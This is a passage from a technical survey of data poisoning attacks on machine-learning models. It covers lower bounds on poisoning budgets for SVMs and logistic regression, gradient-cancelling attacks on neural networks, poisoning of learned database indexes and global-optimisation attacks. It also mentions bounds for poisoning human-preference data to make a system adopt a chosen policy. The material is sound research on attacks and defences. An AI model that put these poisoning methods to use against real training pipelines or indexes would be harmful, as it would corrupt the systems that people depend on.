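Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the number of poisoning points needed to produce a target exactly, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Suppose k poisoning points do the job. Then θ* has the lowest penalised total loss on the clean and poisoning points together, so for any other model θ

n[P(θ*) − P(θ)] ≤ Σ [ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) − ℓ(θ*; xᵢ, yᵢ)] + k[r(θ) − r(θ*)],

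where the sum runs over the k poisoning points. The left side is what the learner would save on the clean data by switching to θ. The right side is what it would lose on the poisoning points. Each term in the sum is at most Δ(θ), so

k ≥ z(θ) = n[P(θ*) − P(θ)] / [Δ(θ) + r(θ) − r(θ*)].

The denominator is positive for the same reason as in Theorem 1.

Every θ gives a valid bound, and the highest bound is the most useful, but searching through all models would be slow. The attack already trains a model θₜ and computes Δ(θₜ) in each round, and Δ(θₜ) is the only part of z(θₜ) that is hard to compute. The attack can therefore report the highest z(θₜ) so far. The 2017 algorithm gets its upper bound U* by the same method.

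The one-parameter example shows how the bound applies to the attack. It has 100 clean points, the same filter from −5 to 5 and no penalty. The target is θ* = −0.25, which has a total clean loss of 125. The starting model is θ = 1, and the learner keeps its current model in a tie.

| Poisoning points so far | Trained θ | Next m chosen | Δ(θ) | Lower bound z(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 1 | −5 | 6 | 20.8 |
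| 21 to 46 | −0.2 | −4 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 47 | −0.25 | none | 0 | – |

At first the most extreme point has the largest loss difference, so the attack adds points at m = −5. After 21 of them, the model jumps from 1 to −0.2. Below −0.2 these points have no loss, so they can't move the model any further. The attack then needs 26 points at m = −4 to move it the rest of the way to the target.

An attacker who had used m = −4 from the start would have needed only 26 points, so the lower bound of 25 is almost exact. That bound comes from an intermediate model, since the clean model gives only 20.8. The attack uses nearly twice as many points as necessary because greedy selection never removes the first 21 points it chose. For the less extreme target θ* = −0.2, the first 21 points are enough, and the lower bound is 20.

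### Points used on real data

Suya and colleagues tested the attack on linear SVMs and logistic regression, without an outlier filter. They used two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, and the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high income. On Adult, they sorted people into 20 clusters and picked three groups of low earners that the clean model classified perfectly. The target model for each group predicts a high income for everyone in the group. The target models for the image datasets have test errors of roughly 5 to 30%.

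Theorem 2 applies to models that the attacker reproduces exactly, and the attack only gets close to its target. For a fair comparison, Suya and colleagues took the model that the attack had actually produced, made it the new target and computed the lower bound for that. (A corollary covers all models within δ of the original target, but it subtracts a multiple of nδ from the numerator. On MNIST-1-7 with δ = 0.1, nδ is 1,301, which can use up most of the bound.) These are the results for the SVMs:

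| Data and goal | Points used | Budget ε | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, group 1 | 1,866 | 11.9% | 1,667 | 1.12 |
| Adult, group 2 | 2,097 | 13.4% | 1,831 | 1.15 |
| Adult, group 3 | 2,163 | 13.8% | 1,863 | 1.16 |
| MNIST-1-7, 5% error | 1,737 | 13.4% | 874 | 1.99 |
| MNIST-1-7, 10% error | 5,458 | 42.0% | 3,850 | 1.42 |
| MNIST-1-7, 15% error | 6,192 | 47.6% | 4,904 | 1.26 |
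| Dogfish, 10% error | 32 | 1.8% | 15 | 2.13 |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 89 | 4.9% | 45 | 1.98 |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 169 | 9.4% | 83 | 2.04 |

On Adult, no attack could produce the same models with many fewer points. On the image sets, an attack might need only half as many, though a better lower bound could also close the gap between the bound and the number of points used. Suya and colleagues suspect that the gap exists because the attack uses more points than necessary. They found that z(θₜ) peaks in the middle of a run, so running the attack for longer would not raise the bound. This is only weak evidence, because a model that the attack never visits might give a higher value. But the one-parameter example confirms that an attack of this kind can waste half its points while the bound is nearly exact.

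The lower bound also matters to a defender, but it applies only to one set of weights. An attacker may need far fewer points to reach another model with the same test error, as with the improved targets for MNIST-1-7.

### A rival that solves for all points at once

Suya and colleagues compared their attack with the KKT attack of Koh and colleagues, which uses the same target model but needs to know the number of poisoned points in advance. The KKT attack builds on Koh and colleagues' two-point result. It looks for one point per class, and a number of copies of each, such that the target model satisfies the conditions for a minimum on the poisoned data. For an SVM this search is a convex problem. The table shows test accuracy in percent after both attacks have used the same number of points. Lower accuracy is better for the attacker. For Adult, the table shows accuracy on the chosen group,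 which may differ between the two kinds of model.

| Data and goal | SVM, KKT | SVM, one at a time | Logistic, KKT | Logistic, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, group 1 | 15.4 | 0.5 | 24.3 | 0.4 |
| Adult, group 2 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.5 |
| Adult, group 3 | 20.3 | 0.3 | 60.2 | 0.6 |
| MNIST-1-7, 5% error | 94.3 | 94.6 | 96.9 | 95.2 |
| MNIST-1-7, 10% error | 90.2 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 90.4 |
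| MNIST-1-7, 15% error | 82.7 | 85.9 | 97.1 | 87.1 |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 90.3 | 89.8 | 98.8 | 89.0 |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 82.3 | 82.0 | 99.5 | 80.7 |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 71.8 | 71.7 | 99.5 | 72.5 |

For SVMs on the two image sets, choosing points one at a time has no clear advantage. The KKT attack does just as well on most targets and beats it by 3.2 points on the hardest MNIST-1-7 target. On Adult and with logistic regression, the KKT attack is much worse and sometimes has no effect. With the logistic loss, its search problem is no longer convex.

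The comparison also depends on the number of poisoning points. Suya and colleagues set this number by running their own attack until it came close enough to the target. On the first Adult group, the KKT attack cut the SVM's accuracy to 1.1% with 80% of the points, compared with 2.7% for their attack, but did worse with all of them. On the hardest MNIST-1-7 target, accuracy under the KKT attack fell from 98.3% with 80% of the points to 82.7% with all of them. An attacker who can test several sizes would get more out of the KKT attack than the table suggests, but would have to rerun the whole optimisation for each size.

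The stopping thresholds were 0.01 for Adult with the SVM, 0.1 for MNIST-1-7 and 2.0 for Dogfish. A distance of 2.0 guarantees nothing about predictions. The Dogfish attack still lowered accuracy to 71.7%, compared with 67.2% for the target model, so the evidence that it works there comes mostly from the experiment rather than the theorem.

Logistic regression has a similar problem. The difference between two logistic losses isn't concave in x, so the search for the worst point can miss the maximum. The attack still converges if the search always finds a fixed fraction of the true maximum. For the lower bound, however, an underestimate of Δ(θ) makes z(θ) too large, so Suya and colleagues report no lower bounds for logistic regression.

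They also compared the 2017 attack on MNIST-1-7, without a filter, with the target-based attack using a target with 15% error. With a 5% budget, the SVM's accuracy was 97.0% under the 2017 attack and 96.2% under the target-based attack. With a 30% budget, the accuracies were 92.9% and 84.3%, so the target-based attack caused more than twice as many errors. The 2017 attack uses its budget to raise the combined loss, part of which stays on the poisoning points. Using a target built for its errors avoids that waste but requires finding a good target first, and nobody has a method for finding the best one.

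### A threshold on the budget

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Lu, Kamath and Yu, gives a much simpler test of whether a target is within reach. It starts from the condition that the poisoning points cancel the clean gradient at the target:

∇C(θ*) + ε · (average gradient of the poisoning points at θ*) = 0.

Take the inner product of this equation with θ*. For a linear model, a point's contribution then depends only on its margin t = y⟨θ*, x⟩. With the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the contribution is −t/(1 + eᵗ), which is never below about −0.278 for any input whatsoever. If ⟨θ*, ∇C(θ*)⟩ is positive, the poisoning points have to cancel it with negative contributions, and they can only do so if

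ε ≥ τ = ⟨θ*, ∇C(θ*)⟩/0.278.

The inner product measures how the clean loss changes when all the weights grow by the same factor. If it is negative, τ is zero. Points with very negative margins make arbitrarily large positive contributions, so a tiny budget is enough. There is no limit to how strongly a poisoning point can push the weights to shrink, but there is a limit to how strongly each one can push them to grow.

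For logistic regression with unrestricted inputs, reaching τ is also sufficient. The attacker can place all the poisoned points along the direction of the clean gradient, so whether their gradients cancel it depends on a single number. For the hinge loss, the divisor is 1 instead of 0.278, so τ is 0.25 for the target −0.25 in the one-parameter example. This matches the lower bound of 25 points from Theorem 2.

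We can explain this agreement by substituting a slightly shrunken copy of the target, (1 − h)θ*, into z(θ) and leaving out the penalty. As h goes to zero, the numerator approaches hn⟨θ*, ∇C(θ*)⟩ and the denominator approaches 0.278h for the logistic loss, so z(θ) approaches nτ. Theorem 2 is therefore at least as strong as the threshold, and the two coincide for linear classifiers with unrestricted inputs. Lu, Kamath and Yu point out that Theorem 2 is hard to evaluate even for logistic regression, while computing τ takes one gradient of the clean loss.

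The simple formula for τ ignores the feasible set, so with an outlier filter it is still a valid lower bound but may be far too low. For the target θ* = 0.5, the clean slope gives a negative inner product and τ = 0. But if the filter limits m to the range from −5 to 5, comparing the target with θ = 1 in Theorem 2 gives 50/2.5 = 20 points, which is the right answer.

τ does not protect an unfiltered learner either. Scaling down all the weights of a linear classifier moves τ towards zero without changing any predictions. With 100 clean points and no filter, one poisoning point at m = −101 is enough to train the model to θ = −1/101, which misclassifies every clean point. Lu, Kamath and Yu halved the weights of a target model for logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits. Its τ dropped from 1.15 to 0.54, and the accuracy loss with a 3% budget rose from 23 to 44 percentage points.

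The threshold τ has been called a phase transition, and it is one for exact targets. On a toy set of 200 points in two dimensions, the attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% once the budget reached τ. Least-squares regression has no such transition, because the gradients of poisoned points can cancel any gradient from the clean data. If the inputs are unrestricted, any positive budget is therefore enough to reach any target.

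### Neural networks

Without convexity, the regret argument no longer shows that an attack is close to optimal, and the threshold guarantees less. Training can still settle at a model only if the gradient there is zero, so a budget below the threshold rules out reaching the target exactly. A larger budget doesn't guarantee success, because the equations for the deeper layers may have no solution, and even if training could settle at the target, it may stop somewhere else.

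Lu, Kamath and Yu tested this with an attack called Gradient Canceling. It fixes a target model and moves all the poisoning points by gradient descent until their gradient comes as close as possible to cancelling the gradient of the clean data, which avoids retraining in every round. The targets come from a method that directly overwrites a trained network's weights to make it perform badly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost after retraining from scratch.

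| Data and model | Loss at the target | τ | Loss at ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.9 | 1.15 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 20.0 | 2.48 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.8 | 0.98 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 1.08 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

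At ε = τ, the attack achieves most of the target's damage in every row. A τ near 1 means about as many poisoning points as clean ones, but much of the damage occurs at far smaller budgets. ResNet-18 loses 13.7 points at a budget of 3%, less than a fortieth of its τ. So a high threshold does not mean that small budgets are safe, because the attack misses the exact target but still produces another bad model.

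The values of τ in the table are also not proven lower bounds, because they come from the two-class formula, which Lu, Kamath and Yu found to predict the results better than the formula they proved for many classes. The proven formula gives values about four times smaller for the ten-class sets and eleven times smaller for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For ResNet-18, the proven threshold is roughly 0.3.

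Some of the poisoned images are also easy to recognise, since their pixel values can lie far outside the range of real ones. When Lu, Kamath and Yu clipped the values to the clean range, the convolutional network lost 5.9 points at a 3% budget instead of 9.6. Sever, a defence that removes training points with unusual gradients, cut this further to 4.4. With clipping alone, logistic regression at a 100% budget lost 29 points instead of 67.

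Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, found an even stronger effect. They attacked a learner that trains only a linear layer on top of a fixed, pre-trained network. The loss is convex in that layer's weights, as in the Dogfish experiments, but the attacker must submit images rather than choose features directly. With a 3% budget, Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy by 29.5 points when any image was allowed and by 2.5 points when the images had to resemble clean ones. Lu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a harder optimisation problem. They improved on it by first choosing harmful features and then looking for natural-looking images that produce them, so the 2.5-point reduction reflects the limits of one attack and does not show that the constraint makes the learner safe.

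Suya and colleagues had less success with neural networks. They tried their algorithm on a small three-layer network for MNIST-1-7, aiming to make it misread one of the two digits. Δ(θₜ) shrank quickly, but accuracy on that digit fell by less than two percentage points, even with more than half as many poisoning points as clean ones. They do not know why, but suspect a mismatch between the loss and the attacker's goal. The attack began to work, and clearly beat random label flipping, once they limited the search to real images with wrong labels and gave the attacker the network's random starting weights. With unknown starting weights, the attack still did better on average, though the results varied widely, and on convolutional networks it was unstable.

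This failure shows how the attack depends on convexity. Two linear models with similar losses on every possible point must make similar predictions. For the network, the search was only approximate, so the measured Δ could be small even if the models differed greatly on other points. Retraining from other starting weights could also produce a different model from the same data.

Other work confirms that poisoning can ruin a neural network, but doesn't make the outcome predictable. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) starts from attacks that feed harmful gradients straight into training and looks for data points that produce the same gradients. Some of these points destroyed the network's accuracy completely, but poisoning the data succeeded less often than feeding in the gradients directly.

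### Later uses of the thresholds

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* applies τ to attacks on single images. One gradient step from the clean model, just long enough to switch the image to the class the attacker wants, gives a target model without running an attack. The paper then computes τ for that model's weights. If a higher τ means a harder attack, τ should be higher for the class that is hardest for the attacker to induce than for the easiest one.

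In tests on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, this held for eight of the ten original classes and failed for dogs and horses. The averages were between 0.04% and 0.34%, well below the attack's budget of 1%, so the threshold did not rule out any of these attacks on average. Success rates still ranged from 57% to 99%. The spread within each group was also usually larger than its average. So τ seems to be somewhat related to difficulty, but it is a poor predictor for any one image. It is also not a lower bound on the budget needed to change the prediction, because it applies to one set of weights and an attacker may find another set that is easier to reach.

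Two papers from 2025 apply the idea of a target model to other learners. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025), on intelligent transportation systems, treats the distance between the learner's solution and the target as a function of the poisoned data and reduces it by a form of gradient descent. Its convergence proof also requires an attainable target and assumes that small changes in the data cause only proportionally small changes in the solution. An SVM without a penalty does not meet that condition, as the jump from θ = 1 to θ = −0.2 after one extra point shows.

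*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves lower and upper bounds on the number of false comparisons an attacker needs in order to make a system adopt a chosen policy. The bounds cover two training methods, one that first learns a reward model from people's preferences and one that trains on the preferences directly. They apply both to an attacker who adds to an existing data set and to one who supplies all of it.

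## Poisoning the regression model in a database index

A database index maps a key, such as a customer number, to the position of the matching record. The classic index, the B-tree, finds this position through a series of comparisons. In 2018, Tim Kraska and colleagues proposed the learned index, which replaces some of these comparisons with a model that predicts the position. If the database keeps its records in key order, the position of a record is the rank of its key (1 for the smallest key, 2 for the next, and so on). The simplest learned index fits a straight line to the pairs of key and rank. To look up a key, the database computes the line's prediction and searches outwards from there, so a larger error means a longer search.

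An attacker who can add records can make the line fit badly. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) was the first study of such attacks. The poisoning points are keys, and each must be an unused whole number between the smallest and largest existing keys, because anything outside that range would be easy to detect. The attacker knows all the existing keys. The learner fits the line that minimises the mean squared error (MSE) over all keys, old and new, and the attacker wants this minimum to be as high as possible.

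Unlike a classifier, an index is used on the same data it was trained on, so its training error matters directly. The training MSE doesn't exactly match the error users encounter, because it also counts errors on the poisoning keys, which ordinary users have no reason to look up.

### Why the regret proof does not carry over

If an index holds the keys 10, 20 and 30 and someone inserts 15, the ranks of 20 and 30 go from 2 and 3 to 3 and 4. Each new key raises the rank of every larger key by one. But the averaging step in the 2017 proof only works if the combined loss is a fixed clean loss plus a separate term for each poisoning point.

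The total loss isn't the sum of the poisoning keys' separate effects, because each poisoning key raises the rank of every key above it. Suppose the line predicts some key's rank exactly. Adding one poisoning key below it creates an error of 1 and a squared error of 1. Adding two creates an error of 2 and a squared error of 4, whereas summing their separate effects would give 2. The average of the round losses is therefore no longer the loss on the finished key set, and a learner's low regret doesn't show that the attack is strong.

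Selecting points by their current loss can also produce a much weaker attack than other choices would. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) gives a small example. The existing keys are 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, and the best line predicts a rank of 0.151 times the key plus 0.730. Of all the unused keys, 20 has the largest error under this line, which predicts rank 3.74 when the key would take rank 5. But adding 20 raises the MSE only from 0.128 to 0.154, because 32, 36 and 39 also move up one rank and a steeper line fits them all. Adding 12 raises the MSE to 0.298, although its own error under the old line is only 0.46.

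### Scoring each key by the error after refitting

A better score for a candidate is the loss after retraining, and for a straight line a formula gives it without a training run. Write X for the keys and R for their ranks. The lowest possible MSE is

E = Var(R) − Cov(X, R)²/Var(X),

where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance. With m keys the ranks are always 1 to m, so Var(R) is (m² − 1)/12 whatever the keys are.

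Kornaropoulos and colleagues use this formula to choose poisoning keys greedily. All candidates in the gap between two neighbouring keys get the same rank, and in every experiment the error was a convex function of the candidate's position within the gap. A convex function is highest at one end of an interval, so they test only the two ends of each gap. The attack adds the candidate that gives the highest error, updates the ranks and repeats. Going from one candidate to the next takes a constant number of operations, so each round takes time proportional to the number of keys.

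On evenly spread random keys, with budgets of up to 15%, this raised the MSE by up to 100 times. An average lookup then had to search about 5% of the data set, ten times as much as before. The ratios are this large partly because a straight line fits evenly spread keys very well before the attack. On keys from a bell curve, which a line already fits poorly, the MSE rose at most eightfold.

Real learned indexes use many lines. In the recursive model index (RMI) that Kraska and colleagues proposed, a first model sends each query to one of many second-stage lines, each covering its own stretch of keys. Kornaropoulos and colleagues first give every line the same number of poisoning keys, then move these keys between neighbouring lines as long as this raises the average error, with a cap on the number per line. On artificial data, the error of the whole index rose by up to 300 times and that of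 single lines by up to 3,000 times. On 5,300 salaries of county employees in Miami, the error of the index rose by 4 to 24 times.

Kornaropoulos and colleagues report that, in attacks on a single regression line, greedy selection of poisoned points matched a brute-force search on every data set they tried. This suggests that the greedy attack is optimal, but they did not prove it.

### The best single key lies next to an existing one

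Sato and colleagues proved the first part of this, that testing the ends of the gaps always finds the best single key.

Imagine sliding a poisoning key to the right within its gap while the line refits. Its rank stays the same, so only its position changes. The refitting has no first-order effect on the error, because the line is already the best one. With w for the slope of the line, E therefore changes at the rate

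(2w/m) · (predicted rank − actual rank).

Moving the key right increases the error if its point lies below the regression line, and moving it left does so if the point lies above. An attacker can therefore increase the error by moving a key that is in the middle of a gap, unless its point is exactly on the line.

It remains to show that a point on the line is never a maximum. Sato and colleagues use a function g that has the same sign as the slope of E, and differentiate it. The derivative of g is a positive multiple of the covariance between the *other* keys and their ranks. That covariance is positive because larger keys have higher ranks, so g always increases. As the key moves right, the slope of E can therefore change sign only once, from negative to positive. Over a gap, E rises, falls, or falls and then rises, and in each case its maximum is at one end. This is enough for the attack,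 although it is weaker than the convexity that Kornaropoulos and colleagues conjectured, which is still unproved.

The same argument works for sliding a block of consecutive poisoning keys. In an optimal attack, every poisoning key is therefore next to an existing key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other poisoning keys. This makes exhaustive search possible for small cases. With 50 existing keys spread over a range of 1,000 and five poisoning keys, it cuts the number of combinations to check from several trillion to at most about 88 million.

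It also explains why an outlier filter helps so little. The most harmful keys are next to legitimate ones, so Kornaropoulos and colleagues expect that TRIM, a defence that repeatedly discards the points with the largest errors, could not remove the poisoning keys without also removing many legitimate ones.

### A pair that greedy selection misses

The claim that greedy selection matches brute force is wrong when the attack adds more than one key. In the seven-key example, greedy selection adds 12 and then 10, but the best pair is 37 and 38.

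| Keys added | Var(R) | Cov(X, R) | Var(X) | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.000 | 25.714 | 170.776 | 0.1281 |
| 12 | 5.250 | 28.125 | 159.750 | 0.2984 |
| 37 | 5.250 | 29.438 | 174.984 | 0.2977 |
| 12 and 10 | 6.667 | 30.556 | 152.889 | 0.5600 |
| 12 and 37 | 6.667 | 32.556 | 168.889 | 0.3912 |
| 37 and 38 | 6.667 | 32.667 | 175.951 | 0.6018 |

For the greedy pair, the formula gives 6.667 − 30.556²/152.889, or about 0.560. For the best pair, it gives 6.667 − 32.667²/175.951, or about 0.602.

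In the first choice, 12 beats 37 by only 0.0007, but choosing it commits the attacker to one side of the key range. The keys 10 to 13 now form a cluster where the ranks rise faster than a single line through all the keys can match, and adding another key there makes the fit worse. Adding a key at the other end partly undoes the damage, because the line can tilt to fit both ends. Once 12 is in the set, adding 37 gives only 0.391. An attacker who had started with 37 would have found the best pair.

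The first greedy key adds 0.170 to the MSE and the second adds 0.262. Since the returns grow instead of diminishing, Mei and Zhu's guarantee for greedy attacks doesn't help here either.

### An upper bound on every attack

Without a regret bound, an attacker needs another way to tell how far the greedy attack is from optimal. Sato and colleagues compute an upper bound on the MSE that any attack can cause.

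They first relax the problem by letting the attacker repeat keys and reuse existing ones, which can only raise the highest possible MSE. By the sliding argument, the best attack then places every poisoning key on an existing key and uses the full budget. An attack with λ = εn poisoning keys is therefore a list d of how many extra copies each existing key gets.

Next they swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, as in the upper bound U(θ) for classifiers. If b is the intercept of the line, then

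max over d of {min over w and b of MSE} ≤ min over w of {max over d of (min over b of MSE)}.

On the right, the learner commits to a slope before the attacker moves and keeps only the intercept for later. For a given d, the best intercept leaves an MSE of

w² Var(X) − 2w Cov(X, R) + Var(R),

which is a parabola in w.

For a given slope, the worst d is easy to find. Suppose two existing keys kᵢ < kⱼ both have extra copies. Moving one copy from kᵢ to kⱼ changes the total squared error by some amount, and moving one from kⱼ to kᵢ changes it by another. These two changes add up to

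2w(kⱼ − kᵢ) · [1 − w(kⱼ − kᵢ)/(n + λ)].

If the line rises by less than n + λ ranks over the whole key range, this is positive, so at least one of the moves helps the attacker, who does best by putting all the copies on one key. For steeper lines, the attacker does best by putting them on the smallest and largest keys. That leaves roughly n + λ parabolas. Taking the highest parabola at each slope gives a curve, and the ceiling is its lowest point, which a simple one-dimensional search finds.

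In the seven-key example with two poisoning keys, the greedy attack reaches 0.560 and the true optimum is 0.602. Under the relaxed rules, which allow duplicates, the best attack puts two extra copies on 36 and reaches 0.659. The ceiling is 0.660, at a slope of about 0.191, so nearly all of the gap between it and the true optimum comes from allowing duplicates. The seven keys occupy 7 of only 38 whole numbers, so distinct keys cannot be packed as tightly as copies can.

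In this example, two extra copies of 13 and two extra copies of 36 are equally damaging at the slope that gives the upper bound. Against a classifier with a convex loss, some split of the budget between such tied points would reach the upper bound, because the combined loss is linear in the shares. Here, one extra copy of each gives an MSE of 0.406, which is lower than the greedy pair achieves. More rounds of an online algorithm would not close this kind of gap.

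### How close greedy selection comes

Sato and colleagues found the true optimum by exhaustive search in 3,000 small cases, each with 50 existing keys and up to five poisoning keys. The cases came from three artificial distributions and three real data sets. The greedy attack always reached at least 93.3% of the best possible MSE, and the ceiling was never more than 1.092 times that optimum. In the seven-key counterexample, the greedy attack reaches 93.0%, about the same as in the worst of these cases.

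Exhaustive search is infeasible for 1,000 keys, so they compared the greedy attack with the ceiling instead. Across 3,000 cases with budgets of up to 20%, the ceiling was at most 1.25 times the greedy MSE and 1.03 times on average. The gap was larger in some tests with other numbers of keys. In one sample the greedy MSE was only 64% of the ceiling, though the average stayed above 91%.

When the keys are sparse in their range, most of the slack comes from the relaxation that swaps the maximum and the minimum, but when they are very dense, most comes from the one that allows duplicates, as in the seven-key example. The stretches of real data in these experiments were sparse. Even the densest kind had 1,000 keys spread over at least 28,000 whole numbers.

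Some of the remaining gap arises because greedy selection doesn't always find the best attack. Sato and colleagues also tried attacks with at most three blocks of poisoning keys: one next to the smallest key, one next to the largest and one somewhere in between. The best attack of this form matched the optimum in all 3,000 small cases. With 1,000 keys, it never did worse than greedy selection and sometimes reached an MSE about 1.16 times as high. However, they also constructed key sets for which the optimal attack has a different form.

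In these tests, greedy selection came close to the optimum without any regret guarantee, but it could do much worse on other key sets. The 2017 theorem establishes in advance how the gap must shrink as the number of poisoning points grows, whereas here the ceiling has to be computed for each key set. This took at most 0.003 seconds with the faster search methods. A small gap shows that the particular attack is close to optimal, but a large gap could mean either that the attack is weak or that the ceiling is too loose.

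A defender can use the ceiling without running an attack. If an index can tolerate a tenfold rise in MSE, the ceiling gives a number of new keys it can safely accept, whoever adds them. However, the ceiling applies to only one regression line, and an index contains many.

### From prediction error to slower lookups

A large increase in MSE slows the search by a smaller factor. Sato and colleagues timed lookups in a sorted list of 1,000 keys, using a single regression line followed by a search that widens in doubling steps. At a budget of 20%, poisoning made lookups up to 1.6 times slower, while randomly chosen keys made almost no difference. A doubling search needs only one or two extra steps when the error doubles, which helps explain the modest slowdown.

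Poisoning can do less damage to a complete index than to the regression model alone. In *Testing the Robustness of Learned Index Structures*, Bachfischer, Borovica-Gajic and Rubinstein (2022) ran the greedy attack on 1,000 artificial keys. It slowed the PGM-index, which consists of many line segments, by a factor of up to 1.3. It had no significant effect on ALEX, an index that leaves empty slots between its records, and the researchers think these slots are the reason.

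*Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (Jue, 2026) confirmed the result for ALEX on larger data sets. Keys added before the index was built slowed it by a factor of at most 1.03, which is within the measurement noise. Keys added while it was running slowed it by a factor of up to 2.8, because they repeatedly forced ALEX to expand and split its storage blocks. Random keys often worked as well as keys chosen using knowledge of the index's internal structure. Maximising the error of the fitted lines is therefore the wrong objective for an attack on ALEX.

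Poisoning affects the PGM-index differently, mainly by making it bigger, because the index fixes a maximum error and uses as many line segments as it needs to stay within that limit. In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) try to increase the number of segments. They start with a single line that minimises its largest error, and again find a case where greedy selection fails. With the keys 1, 15, 17, 21, 32, 37 and 39, the best pair to add is 33 and 34, but neither is the best single key to add. In 9,000 tests with 100 keys each, adding a block of consecutive keys always did at least as well as greedy selection and did strictly better in 3,105.

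The full attack works through the keys from left to right and places such blocks so that each segment covers as few legitimate keys as possible. With a 10% budget, the number of segments grew by between 1.46 and 120 times, depending on the data set. A computed upper bound shows that the attack always achieved at least 52% of the maximum possible number of segments, a much weaker guarantee than the one for a single line. The largest increase was on a data set whose index originally took up only about 0.01 megabytes.

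Queries on the poisoned PGM-index were at most 1.22 times slower. A B+-tree, a common form of B-tree, grew by 10%, in proportion to the number of added keys, and its speed hardly changed. On a data set of 800 million keys from Amazon, the poisoned PGM-index was still about a sixth the size of the B+-tree.

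## Logistic regression attacked by global optimisation

The 2017 attack avoids the bilevel problem by maximising the combined loss. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear (*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, 2024), but that does not rule out solving small cases or bounding their answers. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, keep the clean loss as the objective and search for its global maximum. They obtained upper bounds on the damage, but never proved an attack optimal within an hour of computing, even with only 64 clean training points.

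### Replacing the inner problem

The attacker adds q = εn points. Their labels are fixed in advance, half in each class, and the attacker chooses only the features, which must lie between 0 and 1. There is no outlier filter. For each point, let u = −y⟨θ, x⟩, which is negative if the model classifies the point correctly. The learner minimises

Σ log(1 + e^u) + λ‖θ‖²

over all n + q points. The attacker maximises only the part of the sum that comes from the n clean points, so any loss left on the poisoning points is worth nothing.

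The penalty makes the learner's objective strongly convex, so it has exactly one minimiser, and the ties of the one-parameter example cannot occur. The minimiser is the only θ at which the gradient is zero. An equation can therefore replace the whole inner problem:

2λθ = Σ p y x, where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label, so the points it gets most wrong influence the weights most. The attacker now has a single-level problem of choosing θ and the poisoning points together so that this equation holds.

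This direct form is still hard to solve globally because the sigmoid function that turns u into p is neither convex nor concave, and because both p and x are unknown for the poisoning points.

### Removing the sigmoid

Write φ(u) = log(1 + e^u) for the logistic loss. Its convex conjugate is

φ*(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), for p between 0 and 1.

For any u and p,

φ(u) + φ*(p) − pu ≥ 0,

and the two sides are equal only if p is the sigmoid of u. At u = 0, for example, the left side is 0 for p = 0.5 but 0.193 for p = 0.8.

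Moreira Costa and colleagues therefore treat every p as a free variable and require these left sides to add up to zero. Since none of them can be negative, each must then be zero, which gives every p its correct value. The products pu would make this requirement non-convex, but the learner's equation removes them. Taking its inner product with θ gives −Σ pu = 2λ‖θ‖², so the requirement becomes

Σ [φ(u) + φ*(p)] + 2λ‖θ‖² ≤ 0.

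Every term here is convex, so one convex inequality replaces n + q sigmoid equations. The same substitution makes the clean loss concave and therefore convenient to maximise.

The products of p and x for the poisoning points remain. Define h = px for each of them. The learner's equation is then linear, and so are the limits on the features, which become 0 ≤ h ≤ p. The definition of u, multiplied by p, reads

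pu = −y⟨θ, h⟩.

This is the only non-convex part left. It contains the product pu and the product of each weight with one entry of h. Every step so far is exact, so the new form has the same best attack as the direct one.

With d weights and q poisoning points, there are q(d + 1) such products. A banknote data set with 21 poisoning points has 126, and a spam data set with 276 poisoning points has 16,284. A fixed sphere or slab filter would add no more products. The sphere filter, for instance, becomes the convex constraint ‖h − pμ‖ ≤ rp, where μ is the class centre and r the radius.

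### Branch-and-bound

A solver first relaxes each product, replacing it with a new variable that must satisfy only a few linear inequalities. Suppose a weight lies between −10 and 10 and an entry of h between 0 and 1. If the weight is 0 and the entry 0.5, their product is 0, but the inequalities allow the new variable to take any value from −5 to 5. The relaxed problem is convex, so the solver can find its maximum. Since relaxing only adds options, this maximum is an upper bound, called the dual bound, on the most an attack can achieve. Any actual attack gives a lower bound.

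The solver then splits the problem in two, for example into one case where the weight is at most 0 and one where it is at least 0. In either case, the inequalities now give the correct product of 0 at the point above. The solver bounds each part, discards any part whose upper bound is below the value of the best attack found so far, and splits the others again. The highest bound among the remaining parts is an upper bound for the whole problem. If it equals the value of the best attack, that attack is optimal. If time runs out first, the optimal value lies between the two.

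The method needs a finite range for every variable in a product, and the penalty provides one. With all weights at zero, the learner's total loss is (n + q) log 2, so the penalty on the trained weights cannot exceed this value. Moreira Costa and colleagues sharpen this argument to show that ‖θ‖ is below √((n + q) log 2/(2λ)).

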